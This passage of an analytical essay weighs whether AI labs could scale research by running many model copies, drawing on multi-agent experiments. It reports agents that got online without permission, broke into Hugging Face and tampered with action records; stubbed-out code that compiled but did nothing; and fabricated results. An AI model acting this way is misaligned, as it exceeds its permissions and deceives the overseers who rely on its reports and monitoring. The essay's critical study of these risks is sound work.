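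Kantor and Whalley used public patent records to follow individual inventors from one county to another. Someone could use the same method to compare the patents that inventors had before they joined NASA's contractors, for those who joined in 1959 and those who joined in 1964. This would cover only a small minority of the staff, but it would directly compare early and late recruits.

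## 2024–2026: Whether AI researchers can be added like staff

The Manhattan Project and Apollo both struggled to find enough able people, whereas an AI company may soon be able to add researchers just by running more copies of a model. Comparisons between AI development and the Manhattan Project seldom mention staff, and are usually about money, urgency or who should be in charge.

### Who compares AI to the bomb project

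Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known comparison in *The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of project to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. His main worries were that China would steal the technology and that a single chief executive would control it.

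Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to be doing much of the work of software engineers by then, so his team of a few hundred researchers would have had a great deal of help. Without that help, the team would seem too small, since Oppenheimer planned for about 100 scientists and ended up with a staff of more than 2,000.

American officials have used the Manhattan Project comparison to call for speed. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and a few months later Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in science. His order called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The mission aims to double the productivity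 and impact of American science (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025).

In *Why would anyone build it?* (November 2026), Tallarita went through a history of the atomic bomb to understand why people keep building AI that they think could destroy civilization.

Critics were objecting to such comparisons well before Aschenbrenner wrote. In August 2019 Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, an essay in Durham University's collection, gave these differences:

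- Physicists understood the basic science of the bomb before the project began, but nobody understands the principles of intelligence.
- The bomb project had a clear technical problem to solve, and everyone knew after the first test that it had succeeded.
- Refugees from Europe had brought many of the world's experts to one country, where the war put nearly all of them to work on one goal.
- The government spent an unprecedented amount of money.
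- The scientists were afraid that Germany would get the bomb first.

They thought AI had more in common with the electrical grid, which private companies built piecemeal, than with the Manhattan Project. The only similarity they accepted was that the people who built the bomb had little say in how the government used it.

The point about money is out of date. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies are now investing a larger share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. The point about a clear goal is also weaker than it was. Researchers still disagree about how to recognize general intelligence, but supervisors can measure the results of much daily AI research, such as how much computing a model needs to reach a given score.

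The concentration of experts matters most for staff quality. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* makes the related criticism that the government started and ran the whole bomb project, but not AI development. Conant could ask a university to release a physicist, and Groves could have a drafted one sent to Los Alamos. Nobody has that power over researchers at competing AI companies. However, a company with one very capable model might not need to gather experts this way, because it could run as many copies of the model as its chips allowed.

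Tooze (2026) objected for a different reason in his 3 October essay *Against historic normalization*. He thinks the two efforts differ mainly in their political economy, since private fortunes and risky debt are paying for AI. He repeated a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. That is a good argument about how hard it would be to stop the AI effort, but it has little to do with whether more researchers would help.

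### Copies as recruits

Expanding a human staff quickly is risky because new recruits are often less able than the people already there. Copies of a model are equally able, so an eleventh copy would do as much as each of the first ten, provided there was enough useful work for it.

Copies also need no training period of their own. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that new copies can start with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and background information, and can share code and experiment records. He adds that they presumably won't leave to start a competitor. Tennessee Eastman, by contrast, had to keep training new calutron operators to replace those who left. If a developer corrects a weakness in a model, every new copy has the correction.

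If an AI model has a weakness that nobody corrects, every copy of it has the same weakness. Los Alamos relied on two consultants, von Neumann and Taylor, to make up for its staff's weakness in fluid dynamics. A laboratory staffed entirely by copies of one model couldn't fill a gap like that by adding more copies. It would need a different model, further training or a person who knew the subject.

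Shared gaps do the most harm when copies check one another's work. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 70 percent chance of catching an error in a research report. If the reviewers are independent, all five miss it 0.24 percent of the time (0.3⁵). If they have identical blind spots, all five miss it 30 percent of the time, more than 120 times as often.

Most real reviewers are somewhere between fully independent and identical. Developers usually leave some randomness in how a model responds, so a second copy can catch a mistake that the first made by chance. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, as NASA's engineers showed when they accepted pure oxygen in the Apollo cabin.

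Even a small gap shared by every copy limits how much adding copies helps, though. Suppose every copy misses the same 5 percent of errors and catches the others by chance, so that each copy still catches 70 percent overall. Five copies together would miss about 5.1 percent of errors, and a hundred would still miss 5 percent.

Trammell thinks the biases of today's copies are highly correlated and that this is a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, the physicist who disagreed with Einstein about it. But he expects the problem to shrink, because developers can alter an artificial network much more easily than a brain, and further training could eventually make a team of copies more varied than a human team. This is plausible, but developers would have to find ways to make copies different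 without making them worse.

Copies can also share bad behavior. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Groves could assume that most workers would respect compartmentalization. A company that uses some copies to watch others would want good evidence that the watchers wouldn't join in.

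### How many copies a company could run

Chan and colleagues published their paper in September 2026. The more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They estimated how large an AI workforce one company could support:

1. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. A token is a word or part of a word.
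2. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers.
4. A day's work might really take ten times more or fewer tokens, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

Assuming a company employs 2,000 human researchers, this would be between 1,000 and 100,000 AI researchers for each person. At Apollo's peak, there were between five and six contractor engineers for each NASA engineer.

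The estimate is for total capacity, and a company would not use all of it for research because it also has customers to serve. If it used a tenth for research, the ratio would be between 100 and 10,000.

Chan and colleagues also assume that AI systems reach the level of expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's. Without the first assumption, the number is a headcount that gives little information about quality, like NASA's count of people in jobs that required a degree. Today's systems are useful but uneven. According to the same paper, AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, and by August it was completing 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. But AI systems still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks that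 OpenAI's experienced researchers can complete.

Supervising this many AI researchers would be very hard. If 2,000 people divided an eight-hour day equally among 2 million of them, each would get about 29 seconds of attention. With 200 million, each would get less than a third of a second. People would have to rely on AI copies to do nearly all the checking, which is where correlated errors are most dangerous.

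### The optimistic case

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, an online essay published by mid-May 2025, gives a reason to expect large gains anyway. Its author imagines three companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of an H100, an Nvidia chip:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
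| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company today | What a leading company would have after expanding rapidly | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so each gets 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Its 200,000 researchers are equivalent to 10 million at human speed, which is within Chan and colleagues' range.

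SlowCorp has only a week and a small staff with no stars, so the author guesses that NormalCorp would match its progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp is at least as far ahead of NormalCorp as NormalCorp is ahead of SlowCorp, so it should progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp. The author's best guess is about 20 times.

The essay accounts for the loss of quality in a ramp-up by giving NormalCorp a core of about 300 experienced people. The rest are mostly typical technology workers hired over a few years at high salaries. More than nine in ten of its staff would therefore be outside the core, compared with 77 percent newcomers at Houston in mid-1963. AutomatedCorp has only excellent researchers, but the guess of 20 covers speed, numbers and quality together, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from quality.

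The author also allows for duplicated work. Under the essay's assumptions, NormalCorp's staff is five times as large as SlowCorp's but worth about 3.1 times as much, and AutomatedCorp's staff is fifty times as large as NormalCorp's but worth only about 3.2 times as much.

The argument depends on the assumption that adding labor helps about as much as removing it hurts, which is often false. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will lose most of the wheat, but a hundred times the usual water won't help much. The author replies that AI researchers' computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, with no sign that progress works only within a narrow range of ratios of people to chips. The author also imagines aliens 50 times slower than us, who could wrongly doubt that faster researchers would help them. The author argues that we should expect similar gains, since we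 have no particular reason to think we are at a special point.

This is a good reason not to dismiss large speedups, but it only weakly supports a figure of 20. The essay also assumes a solution to the lack of diversity among copies, though Trammell considers this lack a severe limitation today.

### Dividing research among copies

Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, is less sure that extra researchers can all be useful. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can at least make twice as many goods, but two research teams that discover the same thing produce little more than one would. Doubling researchers therefore helps only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks, run them at the same time, and combine the results.

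He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research is the smaller of the research effort available and the amount that parallelization technology can use. If a project can find separate useful work for only 1,000 agents, running 10,000 gives it the same effective research as running 1,000.

Trammell illustrates the limit with a team trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers would double it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. With a good enough simulator, they could run many of the tests at once, so better tools can raise the limit.

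Both historical programs had tools of this kind, such as the colored card decks at Los Alamos and the documents that let two Apollo contractors work on connecting parts at the same time. But Apollo's staff grew before all its tools were ready, and North American may have hired more people than it could use, since NASA made it cut 3,000 employees.

What happens after AI takes over all the research depends, in Trammell's model, on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

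| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research effort grows | Progress accelerates as the usual models predict |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology advances | Progress still accelerates explosively, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

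He doesn't claim to know which is most likely. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than a shortage of ways to use them, but that this could change if the number of AI researchers grows extremely fast. Because copies share information so easily, he expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together, but the limit could start to matter again after that.

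Trammell suggests testing this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and a fixed time to work on it. The aim is to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

### Whether the growth would feed itself

A company's first large batch of AI researchers matters less if those researchers can build better AI that does the next round of research faster. Chan and colleagues used past progress to estimate whether this cycle would speed up.

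They write the quality of AI software as A and the effective number of researchers as E, and assume that software improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

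Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging their results gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months as at the start.

This is much less certain than it looks. Two of the three ranges for r include values below 1, which would mean that progress slows down. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe, since some of the new people will usually repeat what others are doing. Chan and colleagues mention a likely reason for the high estimate, which is that companies' computing power grew along with their staffs during the years in the data, so the estimate may credit researchers with gains that came from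 more chips. If λ and β were both half as large, r would stay the same but the tenfold speedup would take about 32 months.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need chips for their experiments as well as to run themselves. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a useful test of a new training method takes 1,000 of them for a week. The company can run 100 tests a week. With 20 million AI researchers, 200,000 of them would share each test. They could plan it very carefully, but all 20 million would still get only 100 results a week.

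Los Alamos had a similar limit, since more physicists without more accelerators would not have produced its neutron measurements much sooner.

How much this matters for AI depends on whether small experiments are informative. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion of progress if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. They don't know whether that is necessary. Researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and might learn to predict more.

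One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* thought progress was limited by the number of experiments that could be run close to the size of the largest models. The commenter doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models or tool use by experimenting only on models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, because such models might not be capable enough for the methods to show any effect. Someone replied that a company could settle for a smaller final model, perhaps one trained with a thousandth of the computation, and run many experiments near that scale. They estimated that this would give up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which AI systems doing research many times faster than people might soon recover.

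The commenter's examples are convincing for methods that work only in capable models, but much AI research makes existing methods more efficient, and small experiments are probably good enough for a lot of that work. Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and researchers have to wait for some results before choosing the next experiment.

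Companies have most of the evidence that could settle this. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. If a company with millions of AI researchers still put most of its new money into experiments, that would suggest it was short of experiments rather than researchers.

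## 2025–2026: Experiments in organizing many AI agents

AI developers have tried agent versions of the three practices that made the Manhattan Project and Apollo less dependent on outstanding recruits. A coordinating agent divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines their results, much as a group leader did at Los Alamos. Developers can imitate the careful choice of leaders by having their strongest model do the planning, or by running many attempts at a task and keeping the best. They can also make work routine by splitting it into steps that a program can check.

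Most teams in these experiments had a dozen agents or fewer, and the largest described below had 64, whereas estimates of future AI workforces run to millions.

### Coordinating agents and their workers

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the company's research feature answers a question in these steps:

1. A lead agent plans the search and saves the plan, because it loses part of its working text once that text passes 200,000 tokens.
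2. The lead agent starts several workers, usually three to five, and gives each a separate part of the question.
3. Each worker searches the web on its own and sends back its main findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to start more workers.
5. Another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

Anthropic tested a team like this, led by its Opus 4 model with smaller Sonnet 4 models as workers, against a single Opus 4 agent. The team did 90.2 percent better on the company's own test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

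But the team probably used far more computing. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so the team may have used nearly four times as many as the single agent. On a different test, of web searching, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in scores. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem. That is an advantage when a job needs more text than one agent can work with at once, but the 90.2 percent figure doesn't separate the effect of the organization from the effect of the extra tokens.

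The early lead agents delegated badly. Some started 50 workers for a simple question. Others gave instructions so vague that the workers duplicated one another's work. When a lead agent told three workers to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 shortage of chips for cars while the other two both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic responded by writing rules into the lead agent's instructions. The lead agent must now give each worker a goal, a format for its answer, advice on sources and clear limits. The rules call for one agent to find a simple fact and more than ten only for complex research.

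Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a fairer comparison by giving every arrangement the same computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The teams had at most four agents. In one arrangement, the agents worked independently and the system simply joined their answers together. In another, a coordinating agent assigned and checked the work. In a third, the agents debated as equals, and a fourth combined debate with a coordinator.

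This table gives the single agent's average score and how much better or worse two of the team arrangements did, as a percentage of that score:

| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinating agent with workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
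| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50.3% |

Teams with a coordinating agent beat independent agents on five of the six tasks, but they clearly beat a single agent only on financial analysis. Across all tasks and all four team arrangements, the average change was −0.3 percent.

Financial analysis suited teams because its parts are separate. One agent could study a company's official filings while another read the news about it. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages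 among them used tokens that a single agent would have spent on the task.

In web research, a coordinating agent and its workers did no better than one agent with the same budget, which suggests that much of Anthropic's gain came from its larger budget. This isn't certain, because the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

Having a coordinating agent check the work seemed to limit mistakes. Kim and colleagues calculated that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and teams with a coordinating agent only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. On average, independent agents failed about 63 percent of their tasks and single agents about 53 percent, a ratio of only about 1.2.

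Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Newer models can do more alone, so if the pattern holds, a team would now help with fewer of these tasks. The Manhattan Project did not face this choice because no physicist could have built a bomb alone.

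The formula for predicting results picked the best arrangement in 87 percent of cases not used to develop it, but it was worse at predicting how well an arrangement would do, explaining only a little over a third of the variation in scores. The results for software and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

### How large a team should be

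Organizational research offers a way to decide when to stop adding agents. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares the growth of agent systems with that of firms, whose unit costs fall at first and later rise. It recommends comparing two designs that differ by a single agent to measure the effect of adding that agent. A company can do this much more easily with AI agents than NASA could with engineers, because it can run the same task twice, once with the extra agent and once without.

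In November 2026, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* reported that in small teams of agents building web applications, each additional agent reduced the number of tokens used per agent. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, and beyond that coordination used more tokens than the additional agents saved. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book about managing programmers, which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

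Token use per agent was lowest in the team of eight, but total token use kept rising as the team grew, so eight is not the ideal size for every team. Token use also doesn't measure the quality of the finished applications. Still, a company that expects to run thousands of agents on one project can't assume they will cooperate as easily as eight.

### Choosing a leader or keeping the best attempt

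Oppenheimer and Webb took the most care over leaders, who then directed everyone else. Anthropic's research system is similar, with a larger model, Opus 4, planning and smaller models searching. This makes sense because a bad plan wastes every worker's effort. But Anthropic didn't report results for a team with a weaker leader or with Opus 4 in every role, so this doesn't prove that a strong leader matters more than strong workers. Workers' ability mattered too, since upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens did.

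Running a task several times and keeping the best result has less of a parallel in Apollo, which could not afford to build ten lunar modules and fly the best one. The Manhattan Project came closer when it pursued several methods of making bomb material at the same time. Repeating a task with copies of a model takes only computing power.

But the method works only if someone can tell which attempt is best. If an agent gets a research problem right 20 percent of the time and a company runs ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Now suppose a reviewer accepts 90 percent of the right answers but also 30 percent of the wrong ones, and the company keeps one of the accepted answers at random. On average the reviewer accepts 1.8 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones, so the answer the company keeps is right only 43 percent of the time.

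Running a hundred attempts wouldn't help, because the proportion of right to wrong answers among those accepted would stay the same. A better reviewer would help. If the reviewer accepted only 1 percent of the wrong answers, 96 percent of the accepted answers would be right. These figures are too optimistic for copies with correlated errors, because the same wrong answer may keep coming up.

Researchers have therefore used this method most where a program can score the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list several examples:

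- The Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps new versions according to their scores on programming tests.
- Google's AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms and tests each candidate automatically.
- Agents run by the company Prime Intellect searched for faster ways to train a small language model and reportedly beat the human baseline.
- Wen and colleagues (2026) had agents work in parallel on training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a problem from AI safety research. The agents reportedly did better than people did in a limited comparison.

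Even with a reliable score, no company could try every possible model and keep the best. Trammell points out that there are far too many even to store.

Scoring a research paper is much harder. In 2014 and 2021 the organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave some of the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, was more open, reporting that it had submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a 2025 workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

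Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. The evidence on next steps comes from Anthropic. If these results hold more widely, keeping the best attempt could become useful for ordinary research as well as for tasks that can be scored automatically.

### Translating a program with 64 agents

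Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. This kept causing crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, rejects code with many of these faults before it can run. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought a small team would need a year to translate them.

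*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents rewrote Bun from Zig to Rust in 11 days that May, most of them using an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner first spent about three hours talking to Claude about how to express each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults in it and a fourth corrected them. At peak, 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four.

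The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case they noticed that the new code freed memory that another part of the program was still using. The code looked plausible and compiled, so an automatic check had missed the mistake.

But the writers and reviewers were all versions of Claude, so Sumner needed checks that did not share its weaknesses. One was the Rust compiler, which listed about 16,000 errors once the agents had written the code, and the agents worked through the list. The other was Bun's large set of tests, with about a million individual checks. The tests were written in a language that didn't depend on Zig or Rust, so they could show whether the new program behaved like the old one. In two days the agents reduced the number of failing test files from 972 to 23.

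The procedure did not work the first time. Within minutes some agents were disrupting one another's work with commands that changed their shared files, so Sumner told them not to use those commands. Later, when he asked them to make everything compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty ones, which compiled but did not do the job. They also wrote long comments explaining their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours this stopped.

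Like the calutron operators, the agents followed a procedure someone else had set, and they could see when a reading was wrong. Sumner's job was closer to that of Feynman's group at Los Alamos, since he spent most of the 11 days watching the output and changing the procedure when it produced errors. He preferred this to correcting the code by hand because a better procedure also prevented the same mistake in the remaining files.

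The guide probably explains why Sumner's result differs from those of Anthropic and Kim and colleagues, who found that most programming suits teams badly. Once the agents had agreed on conventions, they could translate many files separately, much as Apollo's contractors could build separate parts after NASA had fixed the connections between them. Someone designing a new program would have to make many of those decisions during the work.

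According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, the project used about $165,000 of computing, or $15,000 a day. That excludes Sumner's time and the years of work that went into the tests. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had a reason to present the project favorably.

Sumner wrote that Anthropic's coding tool had used the new version of Bun since June and that "barely anyone noticed". In July, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, looked inside his own copy of the tool and found a Bun version number that the developers had not yet officially released (Willison, 2026). This confirms that Anthropic was using the new version, but it will take longer to find out whether it is easier to maintain than the old one.

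### Open-ended research

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents work that had no equivalent of Bun's tests. They took the main questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt. The other was about how a model that makes predictions from tabular data can detect that new data no longer resemble the old. The original researchers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

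Each run used Claude Opus 4.8, which could start other agents to help it. Each run had six days, $3,000 for running models, and chips for experiments. The researchers fixed a bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but otherwise the agents worked without help. They read the literature, fixed faults in their computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own, but the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. In the study of personalities, the agent planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the other study, the agent dropped six approaches in the first 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, although it had tried only a few.

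The agents got good advice but used it poorly. Their own AI reviewer saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human experts found later. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the one outside AI tool that had reviewed an early draft favorably. Phillips's 1965 review of North American was also accurate but did not fix the company's problems.

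These results don't show that the AI reviewer was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this. To measure the reviewer's judgment, they would have to give it good papers as well as bad ones.

The lead agents did better at checking their own workers. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a worker invented or misreported a result, and the lead agent, which had been told to check the workers' work, caught all five. A lead agent could compare a report with the experiment's records, but it had no comparable record to show whether the question was worth pursuing.

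They repeated one of the studies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. The Sol agent used more realistic data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The Opus agents made the opposite mistake, leaving more than half of their money unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Several of the researchers who ran the study were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could judge. Before the experiments, they asked 12 collaborators to predict the results. The median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30 percent, but nine of the 11 who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, which didn't happen.

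No human researcher did the same task under the same time limit, either. The original research took months, so we don't know how many good researchers would have written an acceptable paper in six days. This limitation is less serious because the agents left much of their budget unused, and the reviewers objected to the agents' reasoning and choice of data, not to the number of experiments.

A better model did not easily repair the organization either. After early trials, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' instructions and tools. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the main problems. Anthropic had more success with a much narrower job. An agent tried out a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrote the tool's description, and other agents then finished their tasks 40 percent faster. In that case the company could measure whether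 each new description worked.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with little supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and its September post on measuring the pace of AI development acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings. Even if the ratings are accurate, AI may not have contributed a quarter of the progress, since one good decision about what to study can matter more than many completed tasks.

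OpenAI's claims in the same paper are more general. The company says it uses AI assistance in "practically all parts of the company", including training and evaluating future models, which describes how widely its staff use AI but not how much they get done. In July OpenAI also said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models did not mention this. The omission proves little, because such documents are mainly about safety, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

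These reports can be true even if agents are still poor at open-ended research. Much of a company's daily research has measurable results, and agents do well at much of that work. Kirgis and colleagues admit they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions like the two they studied. If very little does, their result is weaker evidence about how fast AI will improve than about how soon it will write good papers.

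### Whether human organizations are a good guide

The people who designed these teams borrowed roles such as lead researcher, reviewer and worker from human institutions. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, want them to borrow much more. The three work at Google, and Evans is also a sociologist at the University of Chicago. They point out that researchers have spent a century studying how team size, hierarchy, division of labor and disagreement affect what groups achieve, and they think developers have used almost none of this research to improve AI reasoning.

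Their argument begins with earlier experiments on single models. Evans and others found that models trained to reason before answering produce something like a debate, questioning and correcting their own reasoning from different points of view, though nobody had trained them to do this. Encouraging the debate made the models more accurate. If one model reasons better by imitating a group, they argue, well-organized groups of models should do better still.

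Evans and colleagues also argue that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury must do, whoever fills the roles. Short training at Oak Ridge relied on similar reasoning. But a court also needs a judge with good judgment, and the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that defining an agent's role does not give the agent good judgment.

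The network scientist Petter Holme replied in March 2026 with *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He admires Evans's work but finds the argument hollow, because groups can be collectively stupid as well as collectively intelligent. He suggests that the two forces might now roughly cancel out, in which case more interaction among agents would not help them much. He cites the falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size. He also thinks people should stop arguing from analogies with human society, though he admits that he has just done so himself.

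Neither essay reports a new experiment that would settle the matter. Kim and colleagues' average of −0.3 percent is close to the balance Holme imagined, but it combines large gains on one kind of task with large losses on another. A developer who knew which kind of task was coming could choose the better arrangement, so organization does matter. One could have predicted the general pattern from ordinary management advice, which is to divide work only if it has independent parts.

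More detailed findings about people may not carry over to AI agents. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, which Evans co-wrote, is a 2022 study of human scientists. In tests by Kim and colleagues, agent teams of equals did better than teams with a coordinator on web research and office tasks but worse on financial analysis. None of those tasks was scientific research. A team of copies also lacks things that shape human groups, such as rank, pay and the fear of contradicting a superior.

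*A Society of Researchers* (October 2026) is about designing institutions for populations of research agents, and it draws on classic studies of how scientists compete and share credit. One way to test which of these ideas apply to agents would be to give human teams and agent teams the same problems, organize them in the same ways, and see whether the same arrangements work best for both.
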